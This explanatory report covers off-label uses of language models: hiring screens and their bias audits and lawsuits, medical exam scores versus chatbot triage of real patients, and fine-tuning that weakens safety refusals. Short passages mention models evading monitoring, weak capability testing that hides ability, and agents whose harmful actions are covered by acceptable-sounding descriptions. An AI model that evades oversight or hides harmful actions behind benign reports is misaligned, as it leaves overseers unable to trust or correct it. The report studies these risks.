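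If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit that everyone obeyed honestly would roughly halve the pace, so the index would rise by about 14 points over two years instead of 27. Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve, and doubts that his trend would continue if companies could no longer improve pretraining. They would presumably move money and staff to the later stages, and progress there would speed up. Halving the pace might still be worthwhile, as he says, but it could not keep models below a chosen level of ability.

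Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements", so he and Kaplan are closer than they appear in the headlines. Kaplan wants companies to track more than loss: a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies. The auditors may matter more than the choice of measurements, because a company can also hold down a capability score by testing its model half-heartedly. An auditor who can see the training data and rerun the tests might catch either trick.

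## General language models used to rank job applicants

An employer who uses a general language model to rank applicants relies on it to weigh each part of a résumé, although nobody has trained the model to predict any workplace outcome. This is an off-label use, like judging applicants by their credit reports, but résumés are more directly relevant to a job than credit reports are.

### Turning a résumé into a score

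One method uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train it so that texts about similar things, or a question and the page that answers it, get similar lists. Software then compares the résumé's list, a, with the job advert's, b. It usually does this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common:

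similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they had three. The advert is (0.8, 0.6, 0), one résumé is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another is (0.8, 0, 0.6), all vectors of length 1. The first résumé has a similarity to the advert of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second has 0.64, so the first ranks higher. Anything in a résumé can affect its embedding, including the applicant's name and the length of the text.

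The other method is to prompt a chat model. The employer's software sends the model the advert and the résumé, and asks it to rate the applicant from 1 to 10 or to say whether the employer should offer an interview. For example, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés under different names and asked how qualified each candidate was. The model generates its rating as it generates any other text, one probable token after another. A rating of 7 therefore doesn't correspond to any known rate of success, whereas a calibrated 10% risk of default means that about 10 in 100 borrowers with that score default.

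Developers test embedding models mainly on search and on recognising similar texts. They test chat models on exam questions, programming, following instructions and declining harmful requests. Good results on these tests are some evidence that a model can tell that a data scientist at an insurer and a machine learning engineer at a bank do similar work, but not that the applicants it ranks highest will do the job best. Ranking applicants with either type of model does not involve fitting the ranking to job performance.

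An employer could reply that human screeners have no such step either. They compare the résumé with the advert, and if the advert asks for the right things, a close match is a sensible reason to interview someone. This is a fair defence of using a model to check stated requirements. It is weaker when the model ranks hundreds of people who all meet them, because the order then depends on differences the employer never specified.

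### The same résumé under different names

The best-known early audit, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), tested the embedding method. It used models built for search to match over 500 résumés with 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, varying the names on the résumés. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of cases and names associated with women in only 11.1%. Each case is a statistical comparison between groups, so the percentages measure how consistently the models favoured a group, not how much this disadvantaged an applicant.

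Newer audits of chat models give a different picture. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a test of 14 models on more than 24,000 job postings each, using pairs of applicants who differed only in the race or sex their names suggested. The models answered yes or no to each applicant. These are some of the gaps between men and women:

| Model | Men's "yes" rate minus women's, in percentage points |
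|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of these models, was the only one that significantly favoured men and the only one that favoured white applicants. Later OpenAI models favoured Black applicants, and the racial gap nearly disappeared in the most recent ones. The researchers suggest that alignment training shifted models towards favouring both women and minorities. That would explain why the gender and racial gaps tend to go together, but the models also differ in many other ways.

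Human screeners also treat names unequally. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, while the average gap between men and women was not statistically significant. By this measure, the most even-handed chat models treat names more equally than these employers do, but Claude 3 Haiku's gap was more than twice as large as the employers' racial gap. An employer cannot assume that one model's good result applies to another model, or to the next version of the same one.

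Adding a name to a résumé can also change its rating without creating a gap between groups, so an audit that compared only men with women would miss the effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with nameless copies. A fast version of Gemini gave an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower ratings when the résumé had any name, whether male or female, Black, Hispanic or white. A fast version of Claude gave a well-qualified human resources applicant higher ratings when the résumé had either a male or a female name.

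### Instability behind equal averages

A model can treat two groups equally on average and still decide individual cases based on the applicant's name. Suppose changing the name on 1,000 applications from male to female turns 50 rejections into interviews and 50 interviews into rejections. The interview rate is the same for men and women, but the name change altered 100 decisions.

GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for only the man in 1,750 pairs and for only the woman in 827. The difference of 923 pairs produced the gap of 1.92 percentage points, which implies about 48,000 pairs in all. The answers therefore differed in about 5.4% of pairs, nearly three times the net gap. Some of those differences may have been random variation that would also have appeared if the researchers had asked about the same applicant twice.

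Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined a less direct use, in which a model summarises résumés for someone else to assess. They varied the names on synthetic résumés and analysed nearly a million summaries from four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the name, but the evaluative language did, mostly in the most extreme summaries and especially with open-source models. In a simulation where another model made the hiring decisions, these differences made outcomes less stable in both directions instead of consistently hurting one group. Nghiem and colleagues warn that ordinary fairness audits could miss this.

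The order in which applicants are presented also affects the model's choice. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a male name and one with a female name. The models chose the candidate with the female name about 57% of the time and the candidate listed first nearly two-thirds of the time. An employer can correct for the order effect by asking again with the order reversed, which doubles the cost. Without this correction, the ranking may depend partly on when people applied.

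The wording of the advert also affects the results. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated jobs and applicants from 1 to 10. In one part, the models played job-seekers and rated their interest in adverts, some with coded wording that implied certain people would be unwelcome. The coded wording alone lowered the scores by 0.73 points. When the researchers also specified the job-seeker's race, Black personas gave the coded adverts the lowest scores, 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Because the models were imitating applicants rather than screening them, these results are evidence of sensitivity to wording but only indirect evidence of discrimination in hiring.

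This sensitivity is a problem for auditors too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can affect its result about as much as the applicants' demographic group does. An employer should therefore want an audit of its own prompt, adverts and model version, because a published audit of the same model with a different prompt is much weaker evidence.

### Résumés written by the same model

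Applicants use language models too, and this can distort the ranking. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) found that models tend to prefer résumés they wrote over those written by people or other models, even after controlling for content quality. In hiring simulations across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple measures that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

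Just as off-label use of credit records gives people a reason to manage those records, model screening gives applicants who learn which model an employer uses a reason to rewrite their résumés with it. If only some applicants do this, the ranking partly measures who knew which model to use. Universal rewriting would remove that advantage, but it would also remove differences in writing from which the employer might have learned something about the applicants.

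### Do the rankings predict good work?

The most relevant comparison is *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Eitan Anzenberg, Arunava Samajpati and colleagues at Eightfold, a company that sells software for choosing applicants and has an interest in the result. The paper tests Eightfold's own ranking, Match Score, against general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, Match Score had an AUC of 0.85 and the best general model had 0.77.

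The study also compared impact ratios, where a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Match Score's lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957, compared with at most 0.809 for the best general models. If employers selected 30% of the most-selected group, they would select about 28.7% of the least-selected group at the first ratio and 24.3% at the second. The results support refitting, at least as a way to reproduce the outcomes in Eightfold's data.

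Those outcomes are probably employers' decisions. Eightfold trains Match Score on which candidates got interviews, offers or jobs, according to marketing material quoted in the lawsuit *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*. An AUC measured against such decisions shows how well a score predicts what recruiters will decide. If recruiters wrongly avoid people who have taken time off to care for a parent, a score that ranks those people lower will look more accurate. The hospitals' cost score looked accurate for a similar reason.

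Research on AI interviews provides better evidence on what happens after hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days.

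Starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, so the company filled more posts and the people hired after AI interviews stayed at about the same rate as the others. This is a gain, though a month in the job is a crude measure of performance. The AI collected the information and people evaluated it, so the experiment does not show that a model can rank applicants. As with the Catalan prison score RisCanvi, much of the benefit may come from gathering the right facts.

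### One model, many employers

Different recruiters make different mistakes. If each of ten employers independently shortlists 30% of its applicants, someone who applies to all ten has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of missing every shortlist. If all ten use one model that ranks the same people in the same order, the chance is 70%. Each employer still rejects 70% of its applicants, but the rejections fall on the same people, as they do with mistakes in a shared credit file.

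Real hiring falls between these extremes. Employers want different things and set different cut-offs, and a model that compares a résumé with an advert will rank the same person differently for different jobs. Repeated rejection does harm when every employer overlooks a good applicant for the same mistaken reason, but it is sometimes justified, as when a person without a nursing licence applies for nursing jobs.

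An employer that switches to another company's model may still get many of the same errors. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made especially similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors across developers.

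This measures how similar the models are, and Kim and colleagues simulated the effects on hiring. It is much harder to establish how many real applicants one model has shut out of many jobs, because that requires linking each person's applications across employers. The companies that sell hiring software may hold such data, and two current lawsuits concern these companies' legal duties to the people they score.

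### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in California on 20 January 2026. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through Eightfold's software, and got no interview. She and Bhaumik argue that the score Eightfold gives applicants is a consumer report, like a credit report, and that Eightfold ignored the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights to see and dispute such reports. They do not have to prove that the score is biased or inaccurate.

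The plaintiffs use Eightfold's own publications to describe how Match Score works. A language model, which the plaintiffs call proprietary, first compares the job description with the applicant's experience and skills. The software then calculates features such as how far the skills overlap, how well the seniority fits and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done the job well. Finally, a model fitted to tens of millions of past pairs of candidates and positions turns these features into a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Match Score is therefore a purpose-built score that uses a language model, and the audits of general chat models don't show how it behaves.

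An employer who uses Match Score to rank applicants is using it as intended. However, describing it as a ranking by "likelihood of success" is questionable if success in the data means that an employer chose the candidate.

The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it when they apply for other jobs. If so, one mistake in a profile could affect several applications, which is the error propagation that Rona-Tas described for credit files. The plaintiffs say the company also adds information from social media and from tracking people's online activity. Eightfold denies this, saying its software "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" (quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, 2026). The company has also told the media that it does not scrape social media, according to another law firm, Fisher Phillips.

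Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. Its main argument, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), is that credit reporting law does not cover software that an employer uses internally to analyse information applicants provide. On this view, Eightfold supplies a tool, as a spreadsheet company does, and the employer evaluates the applicants. The argument is strongest where the score uses only the résumé and the employer's own records, and weaker if Eightfold also draws on other employers' data or public profiles.

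The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar distinction in a 2024 circular on background dossiers and hiring scores. It stated that a company could count as a consumer reporting agency if it collected consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. A company could also count as one if it generated scores using data from sources other than the employer receiving them, such as its other customers. The plaintiffs allege something close to this about Eightfold. But FindLaw reports that the Trump administration withdrew the circular in May 2025. The statute did not change, so the court has to interpret it without the circular's support.

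According to the law firm ZwillGen, if the plaintiffs win, vendors like Eightfold may have to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and investigate disputes, and employers may have to warn applicants before rejecting them because of a score. Applicants could then correct a wrong job title or add a missing qualification. They would find it harder to dispute the weight the model gives to accurate information, as Eric Loomis did with his COMPAS score.

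Eightfold had the case moved to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by about the end of that month, according to Epstein Becker Green.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its system and getting none. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

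The Workday case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday told the court that two companies built these features and trained them on different data. One of the two is presumably HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. These details don't establish that any of the features runs on a general language model.

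In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she pointed to the number of rejections and their timing, with some arriving outside business hours and within an hour of the application. Such speed suggests that software made the decision, but the software could have been applying a simple rule that the employer had set, such as requiring a licence. Strydom explains that the court's theory covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that employers chose themselves.

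In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

Lin's order of 22 June 2026 also went mostly against Workday. She held that California's employment discrimination law may apply to jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argue that the tools treat signs of medical leave as a stand-in for disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about how Workday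 hires its own staff. The plaintiffs did not have permission to add either. As in the SafeRent case, the ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

Proving the claims against Workday will be harder. In late May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). This protection does not cover the underlying facts about how the tools perform. But the court also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, which belongs to the employers. The best test of the tools would compare similar applicants of different ages, but the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include age, so their expert could not analyse it.

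On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin not to let the case proceed as a class action and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence its AI scored them. Workday also contends that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

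That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most job applications end in rejection or silence whoever reads them. A tool could halve an older applicant's chance of an interview, for instance from 6% to 3%, and nearly everyone would still describe the same experience. A useful comparison needs interview rates by age at employers with and without the tools, adjusted for the jobs and the applicants' qualifications. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

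## Medical exam results as evidence for patient use of chatbots

General language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Citing those scores as a reason to let a chatbot advise patients is an off-label use of them. One in six American adults already consults a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

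### What an exam question includes

An exam question might describe a 35-year-old woman with a stiff neck and a severe headache that began suddenly an hour ago, then ask which of five diagnoses is most likely. The examiner has already picked out the facts that matter, and the candidate only has to recognise the right answer among the options. Whoever marks the answer knows that "subarachnoid haemorrhage" means bleeding around the brain.

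A patient with the same headache may type "could this be stress?" and leave out the stiff neck because she doesn't know it is relevant. The chatbot has no list of answers to choose from. If it suggests the right condition along with two wrong ones, she has to work out which to believe and whether to go to hospital.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this distance the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, which is a large part of diagnosis. In an older study the paper cites, doctors who had read the referral letter and questioned the patient had already reached the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

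Examiners also designed these exams for human candidates, who spend years with patients under supervision. A candidate who passes can therefore probably also tell when a patient has left something out. A language model may have the knowledge without that skill, so the same mark is weaker evidence about the model than about a medical graduate.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, ran an experiment with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with symptoms at home, based on conditions ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. These doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

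The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. In each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each participant did up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group.

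The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants using the models, which implies that a little under half of the control group did so.

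Using a chatbot rather than a search engine made no significant difference to the level of care people chose. Across all four groups, 43% chose correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates how much the conversations reduced accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favored longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because people in both groups answered the same questions under the same rules.

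### Where the conversations broke down

The first loss in the table occurred in the conversations. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of them, well below their success rate with the full text. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

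The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended both a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number to someone in Britain.

The second loss was larger. The relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in only about a third of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

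Better medical knowledge would do little to reduce either loss. A model has to ask for missing facts, as a doctor does, to reduce the first. Reducing the second requires it to make clear which of its suggestions is most likely or most dangerous, and what to do about it.

### Did the exam marks predict any of this?

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a developer could have foreseen the problem from the usual tests. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of licensing exam questions, and the researchers selected 236 about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on questions about a condition were largely unrelated to how well participants did in the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time.

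The apparent lack of a relationship may be partly due to noise in the exam marks. Only six of the questions concerned tinnitus, for example, so a single answer moved that mark by 17 percentage points, and marks that unstable will look unrelated to almost anything. However, noise in the exam marks cannot have caused the low success rates.

Developers can also test a model on simulated patients, which are language models told to act as patients. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their answers also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

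The simulations poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For level of care with GPT-4o, real people did about 3 points better on scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated.

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is named for can mislead researchers and policymakers. It includes a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

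*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two older ideas from psychology, convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 benchmarks. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they differ from those of tests of other abilities. Suppose models' scores on a medical exam correlated 0.9 with their scores on a law exam, but only 0.1 with how well patients did after talking to the models. The medical exam would mostly be measuring skill at exams. According to testing handbooks, validity depends on how a test is used, so the exam could still be a good measure of medical knowledge for some other purpose.

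Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public deployment in healthcare. The models they tested were well behind the best available when the study was published in February 2026, but collecting the data took less than two months, so such trials need not be too slow. Paying the participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900. A company that spends far more than that on training a model could afford to repeat the experiment with every major release.

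### Tests of newer models

Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at conversation, so the Oxford figures may not apply to them. But most tests of newer models have used written cases instead of people.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how well the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 judges how urgently someone needs care. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergencies overall it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives played down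 the symptoms.

The format of such tests affects the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives an example of a structured prompt that tells the model to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. This prevents the model from asking questions, which the Oxford participants needed their chatbots to do. When the researchers used more natural wording, the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, rose from 63.6% to 70.1%, but about three in ten answers were still wrong.

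A single accuracy figure can also hide whether a model tends to overestimate or underestimate urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but assigned the right urgency level to only 45.5% of the 112 cases, mostly because it overestimated the urgency of less urgent cases. A chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would also have caught all 28 emergencies, with an overall accuracy of 25%. Excess caution is safer for one patient, but it would fill emergency departments if millions of people followed the advice.

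*CARE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a real consultation because it includes cases in which the right response is to ask for more information. The 11 models tested, including GPT-5.5, often told patients to arrange non-urgent care when they should have asked first. They also gave that advice in many urgent cases, and recommended too much care for problems people could treat themselves. According to the paper, its test sets are too small to rank closely matched models.

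The paper on the preformulation gap proposes scoring similar behaviour, namely whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, and leaves a useful summary for whoever sees the patient next. These are better to measure than exam answers. But simulated patients also seemed more realistic than an exam and still predicted real people's results poorly, so developers would need to compare the new scores with results from real users.

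### Benefits for patients and clinicians

Other studies have found benefits, usually when software or a clinician did some of the work that Bean and colleagues left to the participants. Xi (2026), summarising a study for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, reports that patients who used an AI symptom-assessment platform became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. The platform was built for assessing symptoms, so these results are not evidence about general chatbots.

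A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before their appointments. Its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean many dangerous conversations if millions of people used the chatbot unsupervised.

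The largest of these studies involved clinicians. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Devex reported that clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

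A randomised trial followed at 16 clinics, with more than 9,600 patients and 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. The tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford experiment. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better notes and clinical decisions, but no significant change in how patients fared in the short term. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD.

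Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Those figures give a range of roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more, and the true range is wider because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients. Still, the result is a reason not to treat better notes as proof that patients' health improved.

The same model seems to have helped clinical officers make better decisions but did not help the British public. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that a clinical officer examines the patient, knows which facts to write down, and can judge whether a warning makes sense.

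### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah instead lets an AI do one medical task under conditions that loosen in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its software can issue a first prescription for acne without a visit to a doctor. The state had already approved a pilot for routine prescription renewals, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes.

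Nolla's task resembles an exam question much more closely than an open conversation does. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, which gives the software the facts it needs. It then chooses from a short list of approved treatments, all applied to the skin. The pilot covers only adults and excludes severe acne. Patients can also message a doctor through the app, which helps them understand the answer.

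*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which runs to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

Accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) quotes a post in which the company promises at least weekly reviews, then a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software passes to a physician. According to the same post, Nolla can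 move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

These thresholds are useful but not very demanding. Finding no serious harm among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none among 500 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. High agreement is also easy on a simple task. If physicians would give 90 of every 100 eligible patients the same standard cream, a program that prescribed it to everybody would agree with them 90% of the time. Nolla's reported figure of more than 96% should be compared with that kind of baseline. A physician who sees the software's choice first may also approve a treatment they would not have chosen themselves. Improvement in patients' skin would be a better measure.

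Sampling will also miss rare mistakes. If one prescription in 200 is wrong, a physician who checks 100 of them has only about a 40% chance of seeing a mistake. That is tolerable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but checking at the same rate would be reckless for blood thinners.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the permission to this one use. It lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal, which the company and the state can amend only in writing. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, or suggest that the state endorses its technology. Researchers tested the liver score MELD on the new decision before the transplant system adopted it, whereas Utah is gathering much of its evidence during use. Physicians are there at first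 to catch mistakes before they reach a patient.

The state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot does not settle whether the software is a medical device that needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, or whether federal law allows only licensed humans to prescribe these treatments.

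## Fine-tuning and agent use: whether alignment carries over

Developers often use ordinary chats to test how a chatbot behaves, such as whether it declines harmful requests. A customer may then fine-tune the model on other data, or turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it act over many steps, such as a web browser or a company's files. If the developer's tests did not cover the new use, that use is off-label, and the model's good behaviour in chat may not carry over.

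### What safety training covers

Developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse some requests only after pretraining, which teaches neither behavior. They mainly use two methods. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred.

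Both methods use a sample of situations, and developers rely on the model to generalise from it. The model will probably generalise better when a new request resembles those it was trained on, just as a credit score is more accurate for people like those in its sample. According to *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), developers still train and test alignment overwhelmingly on text. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) says that such training shapes what a model writes but does not directly control which tools it chooses or what those tools do. An agent can therefore describe its work in acceptable language while doing something harmful.

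### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

The best-known early warning about fine-tuning came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In one part of the study they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of requests and useful answers. They gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after this training, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer got a 5:

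| Training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2 | 0.6% | 12.1% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18 before, although nobody had trained it to give such answers.

The arithmetic of fine-tuning helps to explain this. The training adjusts the model's weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

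loss = −[ log p(answer 1 | request 1) + log p(answer 2 | request 2) + … ]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. Developers track the same kind of loss in pretraining, but this sum covers only the customer's examples. If those examples contain no refusals, no term in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse. A change to the weights that improves the useful answers and weakens the refusals will still lower the loss.

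Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training, or that being helpful and being harmless may conflict. They also tried to remedy the problem by mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Both models are now obsolete, so these figures don't describe current ones. But fine-tuning still gives a customer a model with new weights, which the original developer has never tested.

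### Emergent misalignment

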